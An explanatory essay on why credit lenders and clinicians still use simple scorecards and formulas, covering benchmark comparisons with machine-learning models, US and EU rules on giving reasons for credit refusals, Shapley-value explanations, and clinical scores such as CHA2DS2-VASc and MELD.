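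Logistic regression, however, predicted the average default rate more accurately, with a mean error of 0.08 percentage points. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. The underestimate matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a bank that uses the predictions to set aside money for losses would need to correct them first.

*PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) collected 19 public datasets and compared logistic regression with boosted trees, tuning neither model. The researchers work for zypl.ai, which develops AI tools for credit risk. When they divided the records at random into training and test data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.725 and boosted trees 0.785. In a test closer to a lender's situation, each model scored applications as they arrived and received each outcome only after many more applications,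 usually 1,000. The averages were then 0.717 and 0.753.

Much of that difference comes from four datasets on company bankruptcy, where boosted trees do far better. On the other 15, which cover consumer loans, cards, vehicle finance and small-business loans, the average gap is 0.026 with random division and 0.005 with delayed outcomes. The gap also varied with the amount of data. Across the whole collection, logistic regression was slightly ahead for applications scored by a model with fewer than 300 known outcomes, while boosted trees led by 0.039 with 1,000 to 2,999 outcomes.

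Better data about borrowers can improve accuracy as much as a better model. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.890 for standard logistic regression and 0.894 for XGBoost. Logistic regression on customers' daily account histories reached 0.900, which is not significantly different from XGBoost's score. With month-end figures alone it reached 0.892, so most of the improvement came from account activity within each month.

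### What the gap costs

An AUC difference has no fixed value in money, but a hypothetical example shows the scale. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender accepts the 8,000 with the best scores. Assume the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.715, about 555 of the accepted borrowers default. With an AUC of 0.764, about 483 do, which is 13 percent fewer. A gap of 0.005, like the one in the 15 *PaMIR* datasets, would mean only about 7 fewer defaults.

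Reducing defaults by 13 percent would save a large bank a lot of money. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) also cite earlier estimates that machine learning could reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4 to 17 percent. A bank would get this reduction only if its regulator accepted the model.

### Legible entries in FICO's challenge

Bücker and colleagues took their home-equity data from a public challenge in which FICO asked for explainable models. The task was to predict whether a customer would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years. They set aside a quarter of the customers for testing and compared their scorecard with random forests, boosted trees, other standard methods and two systems that choose and tune models automatically.

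The complex models did only slightly better than the scorecard. A logistic regression that fitted a smooth curve to each of 13 variables did best on the test data, and it is still fairly legible. Several entrants to the challenge also did well with fairly simple models. The winning team searched for the best set of simple rules, and another prize went to a team that combined ten small regression models. The runners-up found that a support vector machine restricted to a weighted sum was more accurate than a random forest.

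Bücker and colleagues attribute the scorecard's good result to the simple structure of the data and to careful preparation by hand. The 23 variables were already summaries of credit records, such as the percentage of accounts with no late payments, so people had done much of the work of finding useful patterns before modeling began. The researchers expect machine learning to gain a larger advantage as lenders use raw transactions and other sources with too many variables to prepare by hand.

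### Hand's case against small gains

The statistician David Hand found that simple models often predict nearly as well as complex ones, but he doubted that such comparisons measure what matters to a lender. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argues that uncertainties outside the usual tests may outweigh the small advantage of complex models. One is population drift. A model is built from data on people who borrowed several years ago, and a recession or a new advertising campaign can bring in applicants who behave differently. Another is selectivity bias, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

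The outcome also depends partly on how it is defined. FICO's challenge counted customers as bad if they were over 90 days late within two years, but a lender could reasonably choose a 60-day threshold or a three-year window. A model that is more accurate under one definition may not be more accurate under another.

Past lending decisions can also distort the data. Bücker and colleagues give the example of loans with a second person liable for the debt. Lenders often asked for a second borrower when the first looked risky, so such loans may have defaulted more often. A model trained on these records, whether a scorecard or a more powerful algorithm, would raise an applicant's score if the second borrower withdrew, even though the loan would then be less safe.

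Several statisticians replied. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that researchers oversell new methods but argued that some are still important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and questioned only whether they were as large in practice as people claimed. He accepted Friedman's example of software that reads handwritten postal codes, and supposed that handwriting data change little over time. By that reasoning, the case for simple models is stronger in lending, where the population changes, than in reading digits.

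Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave more evidence that simple rules do well, but also described a way to compare models when the costs of mistakes and the proportion of defaulters are unknown. If one model is better across the plausible range of both, not knowing their exact values is no reason to ignore its advantage. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience of credit data to give more examples of complex models failing.

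The newer benchmarks partly support Hand. In *PaMIR*, moving from random division to delayed outcomes lowered the average AUC of boosted trees by 0.032, nearly as much as their remaining lead of 0.036, and changed which model was better on three datasets. However, Liashkov and colleagues randomly ordered the applications, and Baesens and colleagues tested on randomly chosen records, so neither benchmark measures drift.

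Schwartz and colleagues trained models on loans that the lending platform Lending Club issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665 and XGBoost 0.669. The gap may be small because complex models have little advantage on these loans, rather than because of drift. Logistic regression beat boosted trees on two of the three Lending Club tables in *PaMIR* when the loans were divided randomly.

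### Between a scorecard and an opaque model

Lenders can also restrict a complex model instead of replacing it. Boosted trees sometimes lower the estimated risk when an applicant's debt goes up, because of a chance pattern in the data. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by making the software reject any split that would lower risk as debt rises. The software also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order.

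Koklev trained boosted trees with and without constraints on the same data to measure how much the constraints reduce AUC. The table gives the average reduction across three software libraries, as a percentage of the unconstrained models' AUC.

| Dataset | Training records | Variables constrained | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
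| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The highest loss for any single library was 2.9 percent, on the Polish data, where the constraints also raised a standard measure of error in the predicted probabilities by 12.9 percent. On the two largest datasets the constraints caused almost no loss. A constrained model is still only a little more legible than an ordinary one. An applicant can be sure that paying off debt won't raise her estimated risk, but she can't add up the outputs of hundreds of trees to see how much it would help.

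Additive models are much closer to scorecards. They have the form

ln(odds) = constant + f₁(card use) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(account age) + …,

where each f is a curve that a person can plot and read. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves are flat steps. The version that Schwartz and colleagues used, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves from small trees. It fits a tree to one variable, moves on to the next variable to reduce the remaining error, and goes round them all thousands of times. Adding up the trees for each variable gives its curve.

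On the later Lending Club loans, this model had an AUC of 0.674, slightly above XGBoost's 0.669. The researchers had not tuned XGBoost heavily, so the model's small lead matters less than the absence of any clear loss in accuracy. The model could also include curves for pairs of variables, which are harder to interpret. In one such pair, people with high incomes and small loans appeared more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Including as many as nine pairs improved another accuracy measure by at most 0.4 percent, so a lender could leave them all out.

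### Using machine learning to build the scorecard

Machine learning can also help choose a legible model's variables. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on all the variables, ranked them by their influence on its predictions, and gave only the highest-ranked ones to the additive model. Accuracy hardly improved beyond ten variables. The final score didn't use XGBoost, so nobody needed to explain its trees to an applicant.

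FICO describes a more elaborate method that uses an opaque model to help build scorecards. It developed the method for home-equity loans with a default rate of only 0.2 percent. The ordinary scorecard performed poorly because many bins contained too few defaulters for a reliable weight of evidence. A large ensemble of trees did better but had tens of thousands of parameters with no simple meaning. FICO then used the ensemble's scores to estimate the weight of evidence in each bin, and built separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers. Separate scorecards can capture some combined effects, since the same answer can earn different points in each group.

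The opaque model is used to train the legible scorecards, and only the scorecards stay in use. This is the reverse of what happened in chess, where the handwritten evaluation was used to train the network that replaced it. FICO reports that the final scorecards were almost as predictive as the ensemble and still performed well on later data. However, FICO sells both scores and modelling services, and its account gives no AUC for either model.

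The company also has a commercial interest in the wider argument about scorecards. FICO's *Can unconstrained AI/ML expand access to credit?* criticises newer competitors whose scores rely entirely or mostly on machine learning. FICO says it uses machine learning to find patterns quickly but not to set the final weights of its credit score. It also reports that, for people with little credit history, the small gains from machine learning disappear once a model meets the necessary constraints. Koklev's results make this more plausible for small datasets than for large ones, where constraints reduced AUC by 0.1 or 0.2 percent. FICO's point that no algorithm can make up for missing data about a borrower is more convincing.

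### What lenders use

According to a November 2024 European Banking Authority report cited by Schwartz and colleagues, 54.12 percent of European banks use AI for credit scoring and assessing creditworthiness. That figure does not distinguish between banks that produce the final score with an opaque model and banks that use AI to choose variables, check a scorecard or process documents. FICO would count as a user of machine learning under a broad definition, although it sets its final weights by other means.

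The evidence about final scores is less exact. Schwartz and colleagues describe logistic regression and similar models as still dominant for estimating the probability of default. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* finds that nothing has displaced them in regulated retail lending. Baesens and colleagues describe boosted trees, often with post-hoc explanations, as the standard choice when accuracy matters most, and observe that many financial technology firms use advanced AI under lighter regulation. These are researchers' descriptions rather than surveys, so they don't show what share of loan decisions now depends on an opaque score.

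## Laws that require reasons for credit decisions

Neither American nor European law requires lenders to use a legible model, although the survival of credit scorecards is often attributed to such a requirement. Both require lenders to explain their credit decisions, which is easy with a scorecard and possible, with more work, with an opaque model. Bank supervisors have also applied pressure, though less formally, and those in the United States reduced it in 2026.

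### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must do so in writing, and must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

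The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. It can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The applicant in the scorecard example had 526 points and needed 560. A letter that gave her only those numbers would break the rule, but one that listed "share of card limit in use" and "recent missed payment" would probably satisfy it.

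The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lender could therefore lawfully tell the applicant that her card use mattered without telling her that reducing it below 30 percent would have raised her score enough to pass.

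The comments also cover lenders that combine automated scores with loan officers' judgment. If an applicant fails the automated score, the reasons must come from that score. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her, they must come from both. So a lender can't decide with an opaque model and take its reasons from a scorecard that played no part in the decision.

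These rules don't limit the type of model, but they fit scorecards unusually well. Under the comments, a lender can choose reasons from a score by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and then naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Scorecards suit these methods because they already divide the score into points for each factor, while boosted trees need an extra calculation to produce an equivalent.

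A lender that buys a score from another company must still give reasons for its decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relies on a credit score to disclose the score with up to four key factors, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. According to the comments, this list does not replace the lender's own reasons.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

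In May 2022, the CFPB applied these duties to machine learning in a circular, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce the law. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the bureau held that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it missed the real reason. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a model that marked someone down for where they shopped. "Purchasing history" was too vague a reason, and the lender had to add details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. This mattered most for models that use unusual data, since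 a standard checklist is unlikely to have an entry for such data.

Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents together. The bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review, according to the notice quoted in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

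The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The circulars had interpreted an existing duty, and the official comments still require reasons that match the factors scored. But the bureau has dropped its public commitment to a strict reading. A lender that writes only "purchasing history" is now probably less likely to face action by the bureau, though an applicant could still argue in court that the reason was not specific.

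### A separate change to discrimination law

The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, but on a different subject. The amendment removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. For example, a model might refuse 40 percent of applicants in one group and 20 percent in another, although none of its inputs records an applicant's group. Previously, the lender could be liable unless the model met a legitimate business need that a less harmful alternative could not meet as well. A claim now requires evidence that the lender intended to discriminate, for instance by choosing an input as a stand-in for race.

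In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the amendment, lists the notices to refused applicants among the parts of Regulation B that remain unchanged. Borrowers can also still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), four organisations asked a federal court to strike down the rule.

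The amendment has little direct effect on legibility, since a tester can find a disparate impact by comparing outcomes without looking inside the model. It may have an indirect effect, because without the old rule lenders have less reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Looking for one requires a search among models of similar accuracy, much like Rudin's search for a simple model.

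### What bank supervisors ask

Supervisors examine a bank's models directly, so they may influence the choice of model more than the duty to give reasons does. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It asked banks to have independent experts challenge each model, to compare its predictions with what happened, and to document it well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked. The guidance allowed complex models but made them more expensive, because more people had to understand them before the bank could use them.

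On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. It still covers boosted trees and neural networks that only predict defaults.

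SR 26-2 calls for little explanation of models. It treats complexity as a source of risk but mentions interpretability only once, in a passage about checking whether a model's design is sound. It suggests that, for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. A bank could therefore test an opaque model against a second model without explaining either one's individual decisions. The new text also drops the aim of making documentation understandable to outsiders, and recommends documentation mainly for continuity and tracking problems.

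The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not clearly exempt scorecards for being legible. Its guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules only if no statistical theory lies behind them. A scorecard's points are added by simple arithmetic, but they come from a regression, so the guidance probably still applies. The document also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced that regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

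The OCC is still interested in explanations. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a risk report from that spring in which the agency listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. In November the agency published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the title term for AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and makes explainability one of several factors in rating a system's risk, along with the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. Banks may base the rating on the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight instead of technical sophistication, so a simple scorecard used to decide mortgage applications could get a higher risk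 rating than a neural network that sorts emails.

The framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and sets no enforceable standards. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework fails to address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles consumers to reasons, so the audits would be the larger change.

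Some states are moving towards stricter duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. The state's rules also apply to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Showing all the data is harder with a thousand inputs than with ten, but the duty doesn't require the lender to disclose how the model combines them.

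### European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these rules to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused them credit, one person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

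That dispute was about secrecy, not an opaque model. SCHUFA used logistic regression, so its staff could read the weights that were hidden from applicants.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

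This comes closer to useful advice than Regulation B does, since an American lender need not explain how a factor affected the decision. But it doesn't require a particular type of model. A lender using a legible formula can fall short if the customer can't follow it. An opaque model might be acceptable if the lender can rerun it with different data and report the result.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to make them transparent enough for lenders to interpret and use the output properly, and allow for human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It may also favour simple models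 because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines suggest that some uses of logistic regression fall outside the legal definition of AI. How far that helps credit scorecards is uncertain.

SCHUFA has developed a simpler score, which adds up points for 12 published criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and recent requests for credit, to give a total between 100 and 999. The public can simulate this score, in Lipton's terms, whereas only insiders could inspect the earlier one. SCHUFA had started a transparency campaign before the 2023 ruling, so the rulings probably strengthened its reasons for a change it was already considering. It was already using regression, so the rulings did not make it give up a neural network.

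### Taking reasons from an opaque model

Lenders with opaque models often derive the reasons they give from Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort fairly among the participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's prediction among its inputs.

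Suppose an opaque model uses two variables, card use and missed payments, and gives an applicant a 40 percent risk of default. To find the prediction from her card use alone, the software keeps her card use, substitutes the missed-payment histories of many other applicants one at a time, and averages the model's predictions. It then does the same for missed payments.

| Information about the applicant | Average predicted risk |
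|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Card use only | 16% |
| Missed payment only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If the software adds card use first, it raises the risk by 6 points, from 10 to 16. If it adds card use second, the rise is 20 points, from 20 to 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

card use = (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points

missed payment = (10 + 24) / 2 = 17 points.

Together they account for the full 30-point difference between the applicant and the average. The lender would give the missed payment as the first reason and card use as the second. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, so software usually takes a sample or, for decision trees, uses a faster exact method.

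In a scorecard, the points for one variable don't depend on any other, so the order doesn't matter, and each Shapley value is the applicant's points for that variable minus the average. In the earlier example, those values are −26 for card use and −29 for the missed payment. In its comments, the CFPB already accepts this comparison with all applicants.

The comments also allow a comparison with applicants near the pass mark, which can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose that many people who barely pass have missed payments but low card use. The four averages might be 15, 30, 19 and 40 percent. Card use would then get (15 + 21) / 2 = 18 points and the missed payment (4 + 10) / 2 = 7. The lender could defend either order, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

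Shapley values also hide combined effects. In the first table, the two variables separately add 6 and 10 points, but together they add 30. The remaining 14 come from the combination, and the calculation gives each variable half. If the applicant's card use were like that of other applicants, her predicted risk would fall by 20 points on average, from 40 to 20, although the Shapley value for card use is only 13. The letter would name the right factors, but a reader who took the values as advice would underestimate the benefit of changing one of them. A direct test with different data, like the kind the European court suggested, would estimate that benefit better.

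### Tests of stability and accuracy

Some versions of the method can conflict with Regulation B because they fill in missing information with values that typically go with what is known. Suppose a model ignores card use and gives a 30 percent risk to anyone with a recent missed payment. People with high card use miss more payments, so knowing only that an applicant's card use is high might raise her average prediction from 10 to 14 percent. Card use adds 4 points if it is considered before the missed payment and 0 if considered after, so it gets (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 points even though the model never scored it. The official comments allow only factors that the lender scored, so the version in the first example is safer.

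*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest lender could exploit the artificial cases that these explanation methods create. One model in the paper decided German credit applications by gender when it classified them as real, but used a harmless variable when it classified them as artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless variable. This requires deliberate deception and is harder when the artificial cases are more realistic. Comparing the decisions for real men and women would also reveal the bias.

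A more ordinary problem is that explanation methods can disagree even when used honestly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on several kinds of data, including credit records, and found that they often differed on which variables mattered most. The usual reply is that the methods measure different things, as comparisons with the two reference groups above do. That justifies the mathematics, but it doesn't settle which four reasons a lender should print.

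Most loan portfolios contain few defaulters. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets*, found that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, became less stable as the share of defaulters in the data fell.

The most relevant evidence that explanation tools can work comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. They tested commercial and open-source tools on credit models of varying complexity, partly to see whether the variables a tool named really drove the model's predictions. Some tools did well even on complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. A lender can therefore obtain usable reasons from an opaque model, but only if it tests the tool on its own model and loans.

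Rudin's objection that an explanation may disagree with its model applies only partly here, because exact Shapley values always add up to the prediction. Her wider point still holds, since a reader can't reconstruct the model's calculation from those values.

### Different models under the same law

American lenders have to send refused applicants the same kind of letter giving reasons whichever model they use, and companies have met this duty with very different models. FICO keeps machine learning out of the final weights of its credit score, while the credit bureau Equifax sells a neural network whose monotonicity constraints allow it to produce reasons for refusals. Upstart, which makes loans through partner banks, told investors in 2020 that its machine learning models used more than 1,600 variables.

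The law therefore doesn't force lenders to use scorecards, but this comparison can't show how much the law encourages them to, because the companies also have different commercial reasons for their choices. Upstart's business depends on finding good borrowers whom ordinary scores reject, so it has more to gain from extra variables. FICO supplies thousands of lenders, many of which would have to validate a new kind of model before using it.

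Bank supervision is a more plausible reason for banks to keep scorecards than the duty to explain credit decisions. That duty applies to banks and other lenders, yet Baesens and colleagues observe greater use of advanced AI among more lightly regulated financial technology firms. If the duty were the main obstacle, those firms would have kept scorecards too. They also tend to be younger and to have different data, so supervision can't account for the whole difference. Scorecards are nearly as accurate as learned methods on many ordinary loan datasets, which gives banks another reason not to pay to validate a new model.

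Supervision can affect an opaque model, as Upstart's history shows. In 2017, the CFPB told Upstart in a letter that bureau staff did not intend to recommend action against its model under the discrimination law, on condition that Upstart shared information about the model. In 2022, Upstart asked to end the arrangement early so that it could add new variables without waiting for the bureau to review them.

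## Why clinicians still use simple risk scores

Doctors, like lenders, rely on points tables and short formulas. These scores help doctors decide who takes an anticoagulant, who has heart surgery and who gets the next donor liver. Researchers have built learned models to compete with many of these scores, but few have replaced them. The reasons differ from those in lending, partly because American law exempts some medical software from device rules if a clinician can check the basis of its advice.

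### A stroke score for the bedside

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but can also cause serious bleeding, so doctors reserve them for patients whose stroke risk is high enough. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, published in 2010 and named after the initials of its items, estimates that risk by adding up points for each item. The last column shows the points for an invented patient, a 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes.

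| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or similar clot | 2 | 0 |
| Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 |

American guidelines recommend an anticoagulant for men with 2 or more points and women with 3 or more, so her doctor would normally offer her one. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology began recommending a version of the score without the point for sex. That version gives her 3 points and leads to the same advice.

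The whole-number points are crude. A patient gains a point on her 75th birthday, and high blood pressure counts the same whether it is mild or severe. The score also ranks patients by risk only moderately well, with an AUC usually between 0.6 and 0.7. But a doctor can add it up during a conversation, from facts most patients know about themselves.

### The formula that ranks patients for a liver

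In the United States, patients waiting for a liver are ranked mainly by MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, trace how it came into use. Priority once depended on time spent waiting and on whether a patient was at home, on a ward or in intensive care. A points score adopted in 1996 added signs that doctors had to judge for themselves, such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. MELD replaced it in 2002 and used only three blood tests:

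MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43.

Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin, a waste pigment, rises as the liver stops clearing it, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The calculation treats any of these values below 1 as 1, so that no logarithm is negative, and the score runs from 6 to 40. A woman with a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 4.0 and an INR of 1.8 would score 1.74 + 5.24 + 6.58 + 6.43, which rounds to 20.

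The current version, MELD 3.0, came into use in 2023 and also counts sodium, albumin (a protein made by the liver) and sex. If the same woman has a sodium of 131 and an albumin of 2.8, the calculation is as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +6.00 |
| Female sex | | +1.33 |
| Bilirubin | 4.56 × ln 4.0 | +6.32 |
| INR | 9.09 × ln 1.8 | +5.34 |
| Creatinine | 11.14 × ln 1.2 | +2.03 |
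| Low sodium | 0.82 × (137 − 131) | +4.92 |
| Low sodium with high bilirubin | −0.24 × 6 × ln 4.0 | −2.00 |
| Low albumin | 1.85 × (3.5 − 2.8) | +1.30 |
| Low albumin with high creatinine | −1.83 × 0.7 × ln 1.2 | −0.23 |
| Total | | 25.01 |

Her score rounds to 25, and a man with identical results would get 24. The two negative terms reduce the points for low sodium and low albumin in patients whose other results are already bad.

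The 1.33 points added for women correct a fault in the older versions. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman could have lower creatinine than a man with equally good kidney function. The original MELD therefore lowered women's transplant rates. Because the formula is short, the people who set allocation policy could identify the cause and add a correction whose size everyone can see. In early studies, the estimated benefit of MELD 3.0 was at least 20 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. Its AUC for death within 90 days was 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the previous version.

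### Ranking patients well and stating the wrong risk

AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which is whether the stated risks are right. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20 percent have the event. Halving every patient's stated risk would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but doctors would treat too few people.

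*A novel machine learning-based cancer-specific cardiovascular disease risk score* tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American formula for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, on people with three kinds of cancer.

| Cancer | AUC of standard formula | Average predicted risk | Actual risk | AUC of learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.73 | 10.2% | 21.3% | 0.84 |
| Colorectal | 0.65 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 0.76 |
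| Lung | 0.76 | 28.4% | 27.6% | 0.83 |

The formula ranked patients by risk about equally well in breast and lung cancer, but it predicted half the true risk for breast cancer, nearly the right risk for lung cancer, and almost twice the true risk for colorectal cancer. The learned score ranked patients better in all three groups. However, its developers designed it for cancer patients, while the standard formula came from the general population, so part of the learned score's advantage probably comes from the data rather than the method.

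Poor calibration is often easy to repair. A statistician with enough local outcome data can add a constant to every patient's log odds, which leaves the patients' ranking unchanged. For the breast cancer patients, adding about 0.87 would raise a stated risk of 10.2 percent to 21.3 percent.

How much calibration matters depends on how a score is used. MELD is used to rank waiting patients by how sick they are, so only the order matters. An anticoagulant is worth taking only if the risk of a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding, and that comparison requires accurate probabilities. CHA₂DS₂-VASc gives points instead of a percentage, and studies of different populations have found quite different yearly stroke rates for the same number of points.

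Learned models can be badly calibrated too. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* trained ten algorithms to predict heart complications after surgery and tested them at a second hospital. The algorithm that ranked patients best there (AUC 0.738) was poorly calibrated, though the training data included only 27 complications. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) concerns large pretrained models such as TabPFN, which predicted too few defaults on credit data. It bases the conclusion in its title on a preregistered simulation, in which the researchers knew each patient's true risk.

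### Comparisons on ordinary patient records

The best-known review of the subject, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), found no average gain from machine learning. It covered 282 comparisons of AUC from 71 studies, published in 2016 and 2017, that predicted a yes-or-no outcome with both logistic regression and a learned method. The reviewers marked a comparison as at high risk of bias if, for example, the researchers had tested a model on data used to build it or had given the two methods different variables.

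They measured the difference on a scale that stretches out values near 1,

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)).

In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUC between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.18. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, a lead of 0.34 gives the learned model an AUC of 0.85. The margin of error in the comparisons at low risk of bias corresponds to an AUC between about 0.77 and 0.83, so a modest average gain or loss remains possible.

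Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that clinical outcomes depend too much on chance for a flexible method to improve predictions much. Machine learning does best where the inputs nearly determine the answer, as in reading handwriting. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and history often have different outcomes, and no model can predict the difference from those facts alone.

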